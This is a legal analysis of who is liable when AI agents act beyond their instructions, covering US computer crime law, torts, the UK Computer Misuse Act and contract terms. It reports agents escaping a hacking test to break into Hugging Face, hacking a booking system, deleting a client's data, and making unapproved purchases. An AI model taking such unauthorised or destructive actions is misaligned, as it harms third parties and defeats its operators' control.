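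The panel decided that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers because of how the requests travel. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site. The browser on the user's machine then contacts Amazon. Access means entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers never entered Amazon's. The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for asking an agent to do their shopping.

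The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had argued for this result in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined. Andrew Crocker was one of three EFF lawyers on the brief. The court credited EFF with the clearest description of the technology. EFF welcomed the ruling because, in its view, large companies too often use the CFAA against small developers of useful tools.

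On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and the lawsuit continues in the district court.

The ruling depends largely on where the software runs. The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power's own systems had sent messages directly to Facebook, and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that direct contact between a developer's servers and a website could change the outcome. Many agents make that kind of contact. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, works on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides. If two agents followed the same instruction and bought the same kettle,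 only one of their developers might have "accessed" the shop. That is a defensible reading of "access", but a strange basis for deciding who might have committed a crime.

The panel did not decide the question of authorisation or the $5,000 loss requirement, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026). It also declined to say whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, "including tort claims", and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting beneath McCarthy's article, asks where this leaves the users, since Amazon might be able to sue them if they are the ones who access Amazon.

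A user whose agent simply buys the kettle they asked for has little to fear. But under the same reasoning, if an agent on the user's laptop broke into the shop's stock system, the user would be the one who accessed it. The ruling also helps OpenAI less than it might seem to, because the Hugging Face incident involved no separate user. OpenAI set the task and ran the agents, and the attack came from its own infrastructure. If an agent is a tool, OpenAI was operating it, so its main defence is lack of intent.

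At the hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", as quoted by Stockopedia. The panel didn't have to answer, because in its view the Assistant's users had knowingly gone shopping.

### Whose errand was the agent running?

*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), a commentary in the Harvard *Journal of Law & Technology*'s online Digest, argues that courts should ask whose task the agent was carrying out instead of where the software ran. If the task was the user's, courts would presume that the company providing the agent had the same right of access as the user. A website could rebut that presumption by showing that the provider had used the session for its own project.

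Wu gives three reasons. First, people with accounts can normally act through others, within the limits of the task they delegate. Second, after *Van Buren*, someone with a right to enter should not lose it by choosing the wrong software, since a rule against a particular agent restricts how people use their access without revoking it. Third, a criminal law must give fair warning, and it cannot do so if guilt depends on technical details that the parties may not know at the time of access.

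The test also explains the result in *Power Ventures*. Power's messages promoted Power, so it was acting for itself, and Wu's exception would reach the same result without requiring Facebook's consent in every case. One difficulty is that a website never sees the user's instruction. Wu replies that the website can examine the requests its servers receive and obtain the rest through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

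Wu's test is hard to apply to an overhelpful agent because its exception covers a provider that goes astray for its own benefit, not the user's. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. If this had happened in the United States, the agent would clearly have been acting for the user, so the presumption would give its provider the user's right of access. But that right does not extend to removing other customers, so the access would still be unauthorised.

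But the CFAA also requires intent, which Wu attributes to the user whose errand the agent was running. That makes sense for shopping, but in the fitness class case it would treat a man who only wanted to take a class as an intentional hacker. Wu could avoid this by applying the agency rule behind the presumption, under which delegated authority covers only what the principal authorises and acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The user never delegated a hack. But the provider did not take over the session for its own purposes, so the exception for that does not apply. Since neither party intended the break-in, the errand test does not resolve the case.

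### The recklessness theory

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, makes the best-developed argument that the CFAA can reach a break-in nobody asked for. It relies on section 1030(a)(5)(B), which applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". OpenAI had switched off safeguards for a hacking test, but the test environment still had one link to the outside world through third-party software. A prosecutor or plaintiff could call that reckless disregard of a known risk.

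Whether OpenAI was reckless is open to argument. Above the Law compares the exercise to a crash test, because the industry routinely removes guardrails to measure what a model can do, and OpenAI was trying to keep its models contained. But the warnings OpenAI received in May and June are evidence of recklessness. California alleges in its own civil suit that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026)). Those are allegations, and some of the cases may have come after July or been minor. Still, a jury that believed them could well find OpenAI reckless.

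OpenAI's alleged recklessness would not be enough under section 1030(a)(5)(B), because it concerns the access to the computer, which must be intentional. The word "recklessly" in that provision describes only how the defendant causes the damage. The distinction is even clearer in the neighbouring provision, (a)(5)(C), which requires no mental element for the damage but still requires intentional access. The original 1984 law applied to people who "knowingly" accessed a computer. Congress changed this to "intentionally" in 1986, and the Senate committee explained that it did not want to punish mistaken, inadvertent or careless access.

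Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in support, but both involve deliberate entry. *United States v. Morris* (1991) concerned the Morris worm, which crashed many of the computers it entered. Robert Morris had badly misjudged how fast it would spread, and argued that he never meant to do any damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. He plainly intended the access, since he had designed the worm to get into other people's computers.

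*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) has the same structure. Porsche sent a remote software update to a customer's vehicle, and the update caused damage that nobody intended. A federal court in Georgia found that the customer had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA, though it was only deciding whether the claim could proceed. Porsche had meant to access the car's system, whereas in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident the access itself was unexpected.

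Under *Morris*, a defendant need not have a particular victim in mind, since Morris did not choose each computer his worm entered. A company that released an agent onto the open internet with orders to break into whatever it could find would be in much the same position. OpenAI, by contrast, set its models to attack test systems. Anthropic's case involving Claude Opus 4.7 is a little closer, because a human gave the model the name of a company to attack. But the people running that test believed the company was fictional and the internet connection was closed.

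### Can intent come from somewhere else?

Current law does not let a court treat an AI agent as an employee, a person whose intentions can be attributed to the employer. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in reports of the Hugging Face attack, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. That is a fair description, because companies can be criminally liable for what their employees do at work. But Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer who has litigated hacking cases for years, told TechCrunch that an AI agent is not like an employee in this respect, according to ifeng's summary. The Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as a tool supports the same conclusion. Ohm himself seems to have been identifying a gap in the law, since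 he said at the same hearing that it was hard to assign responsibility for computer crimes without human intent.

**From repetition.** Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it had not known what its agents might do. He thinks that after a second, third or fourth incident, a further break-in is at least "knowing". The law sometimes treats people as intending a result they know is practically certain. But a lab can know that agents sometimes break out without knowing that a particular one will. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, about one for every 47,000. No single run was likely to end in a break-in, though a lab that did millions of runs without changing anything could be nearly sure of one eventually. Courts are wary of treating that kind of statistical knowledge as intent. For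 example, a construction company that expects a fatal accident at some point in twenty years of building does not intend the death.

Kajunju's argument would be much stronger against a company that kept running the same model in the same faulty environment after the model had already broken out. It would be stronger still if a person read a log entry about attacking a third party and let the agent continue, because that person would have chosen to continue the access. OpenAI says it did not notice the suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the agents had stopped.

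Under the rule of **wilful blindness**, people who deliberately avoid learning a fact can count as knowing it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that the rule could matter where a company deploys a highly capable agent and avoids asking how it gets results. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps not to confirm it. Recklessness is not enough. On the public evidence, the decision by OpenAI's staff to let the tests continue after the June alert looks more like poor judgement than deliberate avoidance. Wilful blindness is also a substitute for knowledge, so a court would have to accept it as a substitute for intent too.

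Alston & Bird is more cautious about an agent that nobody told to hack and that had shown no earlier warning signs, because intent or knowledge might be hard to prove. Evidence that the operator had ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or granted excessive permissions could change the analysis. The firm also says that if a user gives a broad goal to an agent with known hacking abilities, a court might ask whether the break-in was foreseeable. Foreseeability is often enough in ordinary negligence law, but under the CFAA it can only be evidence that somebody knew.

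### Civil suits and negligent design

Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could sue under section 1030(g) on a theory of "recklessness or foreseeability". That would be difficult because the same subsection bars suits for "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware", a limit Congress added in 2001. A claim that a developer carelessly trained a model that breaks into computers looks very much like a claim for negligent software design.

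A plaintiff could try to avoid the bar by challenging how the company ran its test instead of how it built the model, since a badly isolated test environment is arguably an operational failure. But the plaintiff would still have to prove intentional access. The bar applies only to CFAA claims, so the victim can still bring a negligence or product liability claim under state law.

No victim has yet tested any of this against OpenAI. According to the same summary of TechCrunch's article, Clément Delangue told CNN that he did not want to sue, but he also said that the law must treat such incidents as illegal and hold companies accountable for their mistakes.

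### Will prosecutors try?

On 2 June 2026, several weeks before the Hugging Face attack, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security. The order, as Cohen and colleagues quote it, directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to "illegally access or damage a computer". This includes people who use AI agents to "unlawfully access data or information" and then use it for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

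The order does not expand the CFAA, as Alston & Bird notes. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first but cannot change what they must prove, and the order's terms "illegally" and "unlawfully" refer to conduct that is already against the law. Cohen and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that companies may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order's wording fits a criminal who uses an agent to break in much better than a company whose agent escapes.

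Justice Department policy is a further obstacle. According to a passage Johnson quotes, prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face, it is hard to see how a prosecutor could do that. The policy governs federal prosecutors and does not bind a court in a civil case. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge for these hacks under the present statute.

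*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press article, quotes two other former officials who disagree. Michael Zweiback, once a senior cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, says the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents", and might decide to make an example of one. Kiran Raj thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies intended this. Raj's argument is stronger on the CFAA, because reckless testing is not an offence under it. By late September the FBI had not announced an investigation, and its director, Kash Patel, had suggested to Congress that it would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes.

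Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed changing the statute. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that their AI Agent Accountability Act, introduced around the start of October, would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

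"Should have known" is a negligence standard. The bill would replace the requirement that has protected developers so far with a test of how careful they were, and those who failed it could face criminal penalties. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models could hack, since it was testing how well they did it, so the case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

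## What else can the owner of a damaged computer system claim?

A victim who cannot use the CFAA can turn to state computer crime statutes and to two torts that protect movable property, trespass to chattels and conversion. These claims suit deleted data better than the CFAA does, but they still require knowledge or intent. It is hard to say whether the defendant must have known about or intended the deletion itself, or whether knowingly or intentionally setting the agent to work is enough.

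### California's computer crime statute

Every US state has a computer crime law of its own. California's is section 502 of the Penal Code, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), the computer access law behind LASST's suit against OpenAI. Like the CFAA, it is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue. The text of the California Penal Code's *Section 502* (2024) is broader than the CFAA in several ways:

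- "Access" includes instructing a computer or causing it to process data, as well as gaining entry to it.
- One offence covers a person who "causes to be accessed" a computer, in addition to the person who accesses it.
- Deleting data without permission is an offence in its own right.
- The owner of data can sue even if someone else owns the machine, and there is no $5,000 minimum loss. The owner can recover the cost of checking whether anything was altered, and the court may award attorney's fees.

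The CDAFA also avoids the problem that *Van Buren* creates for victims like PocketOS, whose agent had a valid token, because several CDAFA offences do not require the access itself to be unauthorised. The Judicial Council of California's official jury instruction, *CACI No. 1812. Comprehensive Computer Data and Access Fraud Act* (2025), quotes a 2015 Ninth Circuit decision, *United States v. Christensen*, on the offence of copying data. That offence "merely requires knowing access", and the unlawful act is taking the data without permission afterwards. The deletion offence has the same structure. The statute can therefore still cover an agent's user even if the agent had a valid password.

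The main obstacle is the word "knowingly". FindLaw notes that a prosecutor may find it harder to prove the offence if the defendant acted by accident. But the deletion offence applies to a person who "knowingly accesses and without permission" deletes data. Because "knowingly" comes directly before "accesses", a plaintiff could argue that a user who knowingly sent an agent into a cloud account met the knowledge requirement, even if the user didn't expect the agent to delete anything.

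That is the more natural reading of the words, but a court might hesitate to adopt it. The offence can be a felony with up to three years in prison, and on this reading it could apply to someone who deletes a colleague's file by mistake. The jury instruction doesn't settle which reading is correct. Under it, the jury must decide whether the defendant "knowingly" did the prohibited act, and its example of such an act is accessing data.

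Even the plaintiff's reading does not help Hugging Face much, because Hugging Face would have to show that somebody at OpenAI knew the agents were accessing its systems. A warning can give the operator that knowledge. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit found that Power had broken the CDAFA only after Facebook told it by letter to stop. A victim who notices an agent in its systems therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to tell the operator at once.

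### Why Amazon's CDAFA claim failed too

Amazon relied on the offence of accessing a computer or causing someone to access it. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that the panel held that Amazon's two statutory claims "rise and fall together". The panel accepted that the CDAFA defines access more broadly than the CFAA, but said the focus was still on "the person accessing or causing the access". It considered the user to be that person, so it found that Amazon was unlikely to win. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), the panel also saw the CDAFA as aimed at conduct such as hacking and tampering.

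This reasoning does not fully address who causes access. A shopper who asks for a kettle causes a visit to Amazon, but Perplexity's servers may also cause it, because they direct where the browser goes next. The CDAFA also treats a person who "causes, by any means" access from another jurisdiction as having personally accessed the computer. Amazon could make both arguments as the case continues.

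Commenting on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped brokers get scarce tickets. He thinks courts may now examine how much a provider helps its users, and treat the provider as the legally relevant actor once that help passes a threshold that nobody has yet defined. Cooley likewise suggests that a developer with more control over its agent might be the one who accesses the website.

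### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is the tort of intentionally interfering with someone else's movable property, such as a car or a computer. Wilson Sonsini names it among the claims that *Amazon v. Perplexity* left open.

Unlike a landowner, the owner of a computer cannot sue over a trespass that does no damage. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticising the company to thousands of its employees over 21 months, and evaded its attempts to block them. A divided court held that this was not a trespass, because Intel's computers had kept working normally and the tort does not cover a message that "neither damages the recipient computer system nor impairs its functioning".

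The court also refused to count the time Intel's staff had spent trying to block the emails, because it thought it circular to treat the cost of preventing damage as the damage itself. By that reasoning, a company like Hugging Face could not count time spent keeping intruders out, but it could argue that rebuilding compromised servers repairs an injury that had already happened. The CDAFA covers more, expressly including the cost of checking for damage.

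Threatened harm can be enough for an injunction. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a robot that collected auction listings visited eBay about 100,000 times a day and made 1 to 2% of the site's requests. The burden was small, but the judge barred the robot because other companies would probably copy it, and their combined traffic could slow or crash the site. The *Intel* court accepted that reasoning. The owner of a website that receives large numbers of shopping agents could make a similar argument. But the brief scans that one of Anthropic's models ran on some 9,000 targets would not be trespasses if they slowed nothing down.

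Copying causes no harm of this kind either. In *Casillas v. Berkshire Hathaway Homestate Insurance Company* (2022), a California Court of Appeal case, the plaintiffs alleged that investigators working for insurers had hacked a legal services company's system almost daily for 15 months and copied about 33,000 litigation files. The court dismissed the trespass claim because the plaintiffs had alleged no damage to the system or the files. By that standard, the copying alone was not a trespass when OpenAI's agents opened five of Hugging Face's customer datasets.

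### Does deleted data count as damaged property?

The owner can probably claim trespass to chattels, though the law is not fully settled. According to the Restatement of Torts, as quoted in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2101. Trespass to Chattels* (2025), a trespasser is liable if the property loses condition, quality or value, or if its possessor cannot use it for a substantial time. Deleting files seems to meet both tests. In *Casillas*, by contrast, nobody had corrupted the files and the plaintiffs could use them as before, according to a summary by the law firm Severson & Werson.

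A defendant could argue that erasing files doesn't harm the computer, because the server still runs. This argument is weak if the plaintiff owns the system, because a database that can no longer produce its records has lost its function. It is stronger if the plaintiff's files were on someone else's server, as in *Casillas* and the cloud-bill example. The plaintiff then has to show that the files themselves are property, a question the *Casillas* court left open.

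Other courts have treated electronic things as property. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), the Ninth Circuit, applying California law, let the owner of a domain name sue for conversion. New York's highest court extended the same tort to electronic records in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007). In England, by contrast, the Court of Appeal held in *Your Response v. Datateam* (2014) that nobody can possess an electronic database the way they can possess a physical object.

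Backups also affect how much the owner can claim. Trespass damages cover only the actual loss, so if a hosting company restores a database after a few days, as Railway did for PocketOS, the owner can claim only the losses from those days.

### Conversion, and what the defendant must intend

Conversion, the more serious tort, means taking control of someone else's property or destroying it, and the defendant may have to pay the property's full value. On California's official verdict form, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-2100. Conversion* (2025), jurors decide whether the defendant substantially interfered with the property "by knowingly or intentionally" doing something such as destroying it.

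Conversion requires an intentional act, but the motive doesn't matter. The California Supreme Court called it a strict liability tort in *Voris v. Lampert* (2019), in a passage quoted by California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer. The defendant need only have "intentionally done the act" that deprived the owner of the property. Another case, quoted in the Judicial Council's instruction *2100. Conversion*, holds that mistake, good faith and due care are ordinarily no defence, but also that negligence is not conversion. So a removal company that burns the wrong customer's boxes by honest mistake has converted them, but not if the boxes burn because its van catches fire.

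Liability for damage by an overhelpful agent depends on which act the defendant must intend. The more orthodox view is that somebody must intend to interfere with the property, even if they are wrong about whose it is. If intending to start the agent were enough, the user would be strictly liable for whatever it deletes. That would go too far. By the same reasoning, a driver whose brakes failed would have intentionally damaged the wall they hit, merely because they meant to drive. Trespass to chattels raises the same difficulty because it also requires intentional interference.

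Because nobody at the firm intended to interfere with the client's files, the client would need the court to attribute the agent's choice to the firm and treat it as intentional. The court could do this under Ayres and Balkin's presumption of intent, but not if it treated the agent as an ordinary tool.

The wording of the user's instruction could change the result. If the firm had told the agent to delete everything that looked unused, it would have intended a deletion and been mistaken only about which files were safe to remove. Mistake is no defence to conversion, so that claim would be much stronger. Oddly, a user who orders a deletion is then more exposed to liability than one who sets a vague goal and lets the agent decide how to achieve it.

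### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 is the UK's equivalent of the CFAA, but it is purely criminal, so victims cannot sue under it. Two of its offences are relevant here.

| Offence | Conduct | Mental element |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | Causing a computer to perform a function in order to secure unauthorised access to a program or data | Intent to secure access, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised |
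| Section 3 | Doing an unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, plus intent or recklessness about impairing the computer or data, or hindering access to them |

Section 1 is a poor fit for the Hugging Face break-in because nobody involved appears to have intended to secure unauthorised access, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya observes in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026).

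Section 3 looks more promising because it covers reckless acts, and deleting a database clearly hinders access to data. But as in the CFAA's recklessness provision, that lower standard applies only to the damage. The defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised. A developer who doesn't realise that its agent has left the test environment lacks that knowledge, however carelessly it built the environment. So does a user who asked the agent to reduce a cloud bill and then left it unsupervised. The position is different if someone sees from the logs that the agent is inside a stranger's system and tells it to continue, hoping that nothing will break.

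A security company executive argues in TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* that the important questions are whether the organisation understood what its agent could do and whether it could have foreseen the overreach. Those questions suit a negligence claim, but sections 1 and 3 depend on what the defendant actually knew, not what it should have known. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap here and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would fill a similar gap in American law.

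### The client's $60,000 claim

If the cloud-bill events happened in California, the client's best claim of this kind would be against the firm, under the CDAFA's deletion offence. The statute expressly protects data, so the client would not have to persuade a court that files are chattels. The client would still have to prove that it owned the data, which is a question for the jury. It would not matter that the agent's credential was valid or that the cloud provider owned the servers. *Amazon v. Perplexity* also helps the client, because the firm, as the user, counts as the one who accessed the account.

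The firm's strongest defence would be that it did not knowingly delete anything. The client would reply that the statute requires only knowing access, and that the firm knowingly accessed the account. No court has yet ruled on that reply in a case about an overhelpful agent. The firm might also argue that it had permission, for example under a contract that allowed it to clear out old data. The Ninth Circuit held in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018) that using a forbidden method to take data does not violate the CDAFA if the taking itself is generally permitted. The firm could argue that the same rule covers a permitted deletion that its agent carried out badly.

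Trespass to chattels is a weaker claim. The client can show harm, but it must also show that it had a right to possess the data and that the firm interfered intentionally. Conversion has the same problems, and its remedy, the full value of the data, adds little if the client's loss is $60,000 either way. If the firm had ordered the agent to delete files, conversion might be stronger than the CDAFA claim.

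The client would have more trouble suing the developer under any of these laws. The developer did not know the client's data existed, and if the agent ran through the firm's own computer, the developer may not have accessed anything. In the UK, the client could not sue under the Computer Misuse Act, and a prosecution of the firm would probably fail because nobody at the firm knew of an unauthorised act.

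## Who is bound by the deals an agent makes, and who bears the loss under contract?

Users usually have to honour the deals their agents make, and their agreements with the agent's developer usually leave them with most of the loss. Contract law mostly avoids the questions about knowledge and intent that defeat computer crime claims, because someone who breaks a promise is generally liable even if the breach was unintentional. Liability depends on who promised what to the seller, the developer and the websites the agent visits. Payment law then determines whether a bank or card company has to refund the money.

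### Can software make a contract?

US law let software form contracts long before modern AI agents existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) is a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step, can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or saw the terms. The section also covers a program that deals with a human, as Sebastian Heyneman's did when it agreed to a sponsorship in Davos while he slept.

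According to the official comments, the intention a contract requires comes from "the programing and use of the machine", so a user can be bound even by a deal made while they sleep. That is convincing for the drafters' own example, a computer that orders goods when stock reaches a preset level, because somebody chose the level. It is less convincing for an agent that was told to cut a bill and decided to buy an annual plan. The drafters foresaw that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

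The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, on the explicit condition that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (quoted in TinyFish's *The Load Bearing Word*). E-SIGN therefore doesn't determine whom the contract binds. The UETA's comments go further and treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own, but leave the effect of those acts to ordinary contract law.

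Under that law, a user's two main arguments for escaping an unwanted purchase are that the agent had no authority to buy and that the contract was made by mistake. The first argument often fails because a user who logs the agent in to an account with a saved card may have given it apparent authority.

### When does an error undo the deal?

Section 10 of the UETA lets an individual cancel an order placed by mistake with a seller's electronic agent if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, return whatever arrived and not have benefited from it. A seller cannot remove this right in its terms, but the right does not apply if the seller shows a confirmation screen that lets the individual correct the error.

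The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads this provision as letting people cancel transactions their shopping agents make. That reading seems too generous. The provision covers "an error made by the individual", and the official comments class an error by the software as a "system error", to which this right does not apply. The software must also belong to the other party. The rule may let someone cancel after typing 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website, but it does not apply when the person's own agent makes that mistake.

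Another part of section 10 does cover machine errors. If the two sides have agreed on a security procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that side can cancel an erroneous order that the other would have caught by following the procedure. A business could use this rule by agreeing with its suppliers that any order above a certain amount needs a second confirmation from a named employee.

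Otherwise the general law of mistake applies. In most American states, one side can undo a contract because of its own mistake only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the contract, made the deal materially worse for that side, and was not a risk that side had taken on. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or else enforcing the deal must be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. These rules fit an overhelpful agent poorly, because a mistake is a false belief and the user had no belief about a purchase they had never heard of. A court could find that the user's mistake was assuming the agent would not buy anything. The seller would reply that anyone who leaves an agent unattended with a saved card has accepted that risk.

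It is also unclear what a seller has "reason to know" when the seller also uses software. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The court asked what the programmer of the winning software had known or expected, found no knowledge of any mistake, and refused to undo the trades. That approach relied on the software being deterministic and doing only what its programmer had specified, whereas an AI agent's developer has usually never thought about the particular sale.

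### The $31 eggs

On 7 February 2025, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator spent $31.43 on groceries without its user's consent, according to the AI Incident Database's *Operator* entry. The user, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, described the purchase in an account republished by the NZ Herald. He had asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs that a shop would deliver, and had logged it in to grocery services so that it could search them. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved to Instacart, where Fowler had a saved credit card, and bought a dozen for $13.19. The rest of the total was a tip and delivery, service, priority and bag fees. Fowler found out from an alert on his phone.

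OpenAI said Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and admitted that it had made a mistake. Fowler had authorised only a search, so Operator had no actual authority to buy. Instacart, however, received a normal order from a customer's own account, and a dozen overpriced eggs would not have warned it that the customer had not approved the purchase. If Instacart had insisted on payment, it would probably have won.

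Fowler's better complaint was against OpenAI, whose safeguard had failed, but the amount was too small to be worth a lawsuit, as is likely with most unwanted purchases by agents.

EU and UK law gives consumers a simpler remedy by letting them cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so it rarely matters whether an agent had authority to buy something like a kettle. This right doesn't cover goods that spoil quickly, which might include the eggs.

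### The $18,000 cloud plan

The firm in the cloud-bill example would find it harder to get out of its annual plan. The UETA's right to cancel does not apply, because the agent, not a human, made the error. Unless the firm and the cloud provider had agreed on a security procedure, the firm would have to rely on mistake or the agent's lack of authority.

The provider would argue that the administrator's credential is evidence of apparent authority, and that the firm took the risk by giving an agent a vague goal. Cloud customers also ordinarily buy annual plans. The firm's best argument would rest on the order of events. If the agent had deleted most of the firm's stored data and then, a few minutes later, bought a year's storage for the original volume of data, the provider might have had reason to know that something was wrong. But a court would still have to decide whether an automated ordering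 system should have detected the problem.

The answer could change if agents carry proof of what their users have approved. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols, such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol, that can show a seller the limits of an agent's authority. A seller that sees an agent has a $5,000 limit and still accepts an $18,000 order could hardly argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority to place the order.

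If the firm is bound, its loss may be well below $18,000, because it gets a year of cloud service for the money. Its loss is the value of whatever part of the plan it can't use. The firm should object as soon as it finds out about the order, to avoid ratifying it.

### What do developers promise their users?

OpenAI and Anthropic promise very little in their terms for individual accounts. The terms below come from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Service terms* (2026, updated 13 November), and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

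| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | User is responsible for actions and transactions on their behalf | User is responsible for all "Actions" |
| Warranty | Service comes "as is", with no promise that content will not be lost or altered | Service comes "as is", and actions may not "operate as you intended" |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
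| Indemnity | Business users only | All users |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Here the user promises to pay the developer's costs if an outsider sues the developer over how the user used the service.

OpenAI's service terms also make users responsible for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. If a user complains that an agent went too far, OpenAI can argue as a second defence that the user broke the agreement by not watching it. This clause conflicts somewhat with the product's purpose, since people buy agents largely to avoid checking every step.

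Other companies use similar terms. According to Loyal Agents' comparison of AI providers' agreements, xAI's consumer terms include sole-risk, "as is" and liability-cap clauses. Larger customers sign separate business agreements, but these are not necessarily more generous. Anthropic's commercial terms, as summarised in ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*, limit liability to 12 months' fees and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits or data. ConductAtlas counts comparable clauses on 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks.

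Loyal Agents points out that a company building an agent on someone else's model can promise its customers more than the model's developer does. A customer like PocketOS would therefore need to check Cursor's promises before Anthropic's.

### What could the firm recover?

Suppose the firm in the cloud-bill example pays its developer $200 a month on terms like OpenAI's, which cap liability at twelve months' fees. The firm could lose up to $118,000: $40,000 for its own records, $60,000 that the client may claim from it, and $18,000 for the cloud plan. It could recover at most $2,400, or about 2% of that. Under a six-month cap like Anthropic's, it could recover at most $1,200. If the firm had signed up only three months before the damage, it would have paid $600 in fees and could recover no more than that under either cap.

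The firm might not get even that much. With no warranty, it first has to show that the developer was negligent or broke some other promise, such as a statement in the contract documents that the agent always asks before deleting anything. OpenAI's terms also exclude "indirect" and "consequential" damages, and list loss of data among them. The firm could argue that its deleted records were a direct loss and so not excluded, but the developer would answer that the clause specifically lists loss of data.

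The indemnity could cost the firm more than the cap saves the developer. If the client sued the developer for its $60,000, the developer could ask the firm to pay any damages and the developer's legal fees. The cap would not reduce what the firm pays, since it limits only what the developer owes. But courts in many states, including California, hesitate to read a general indemnity as covering the protected company's own active negligence, so the firm could resist paying if the developer had been careless.

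Individual users also face a procedural obstacle. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to private arbitration and bar class actions, unless the user opts out of arbitration within 30 days of creating the account. Small claims courts remain available. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) summarises a symposium where participants doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims against agent providers, partly because of clauses like these.

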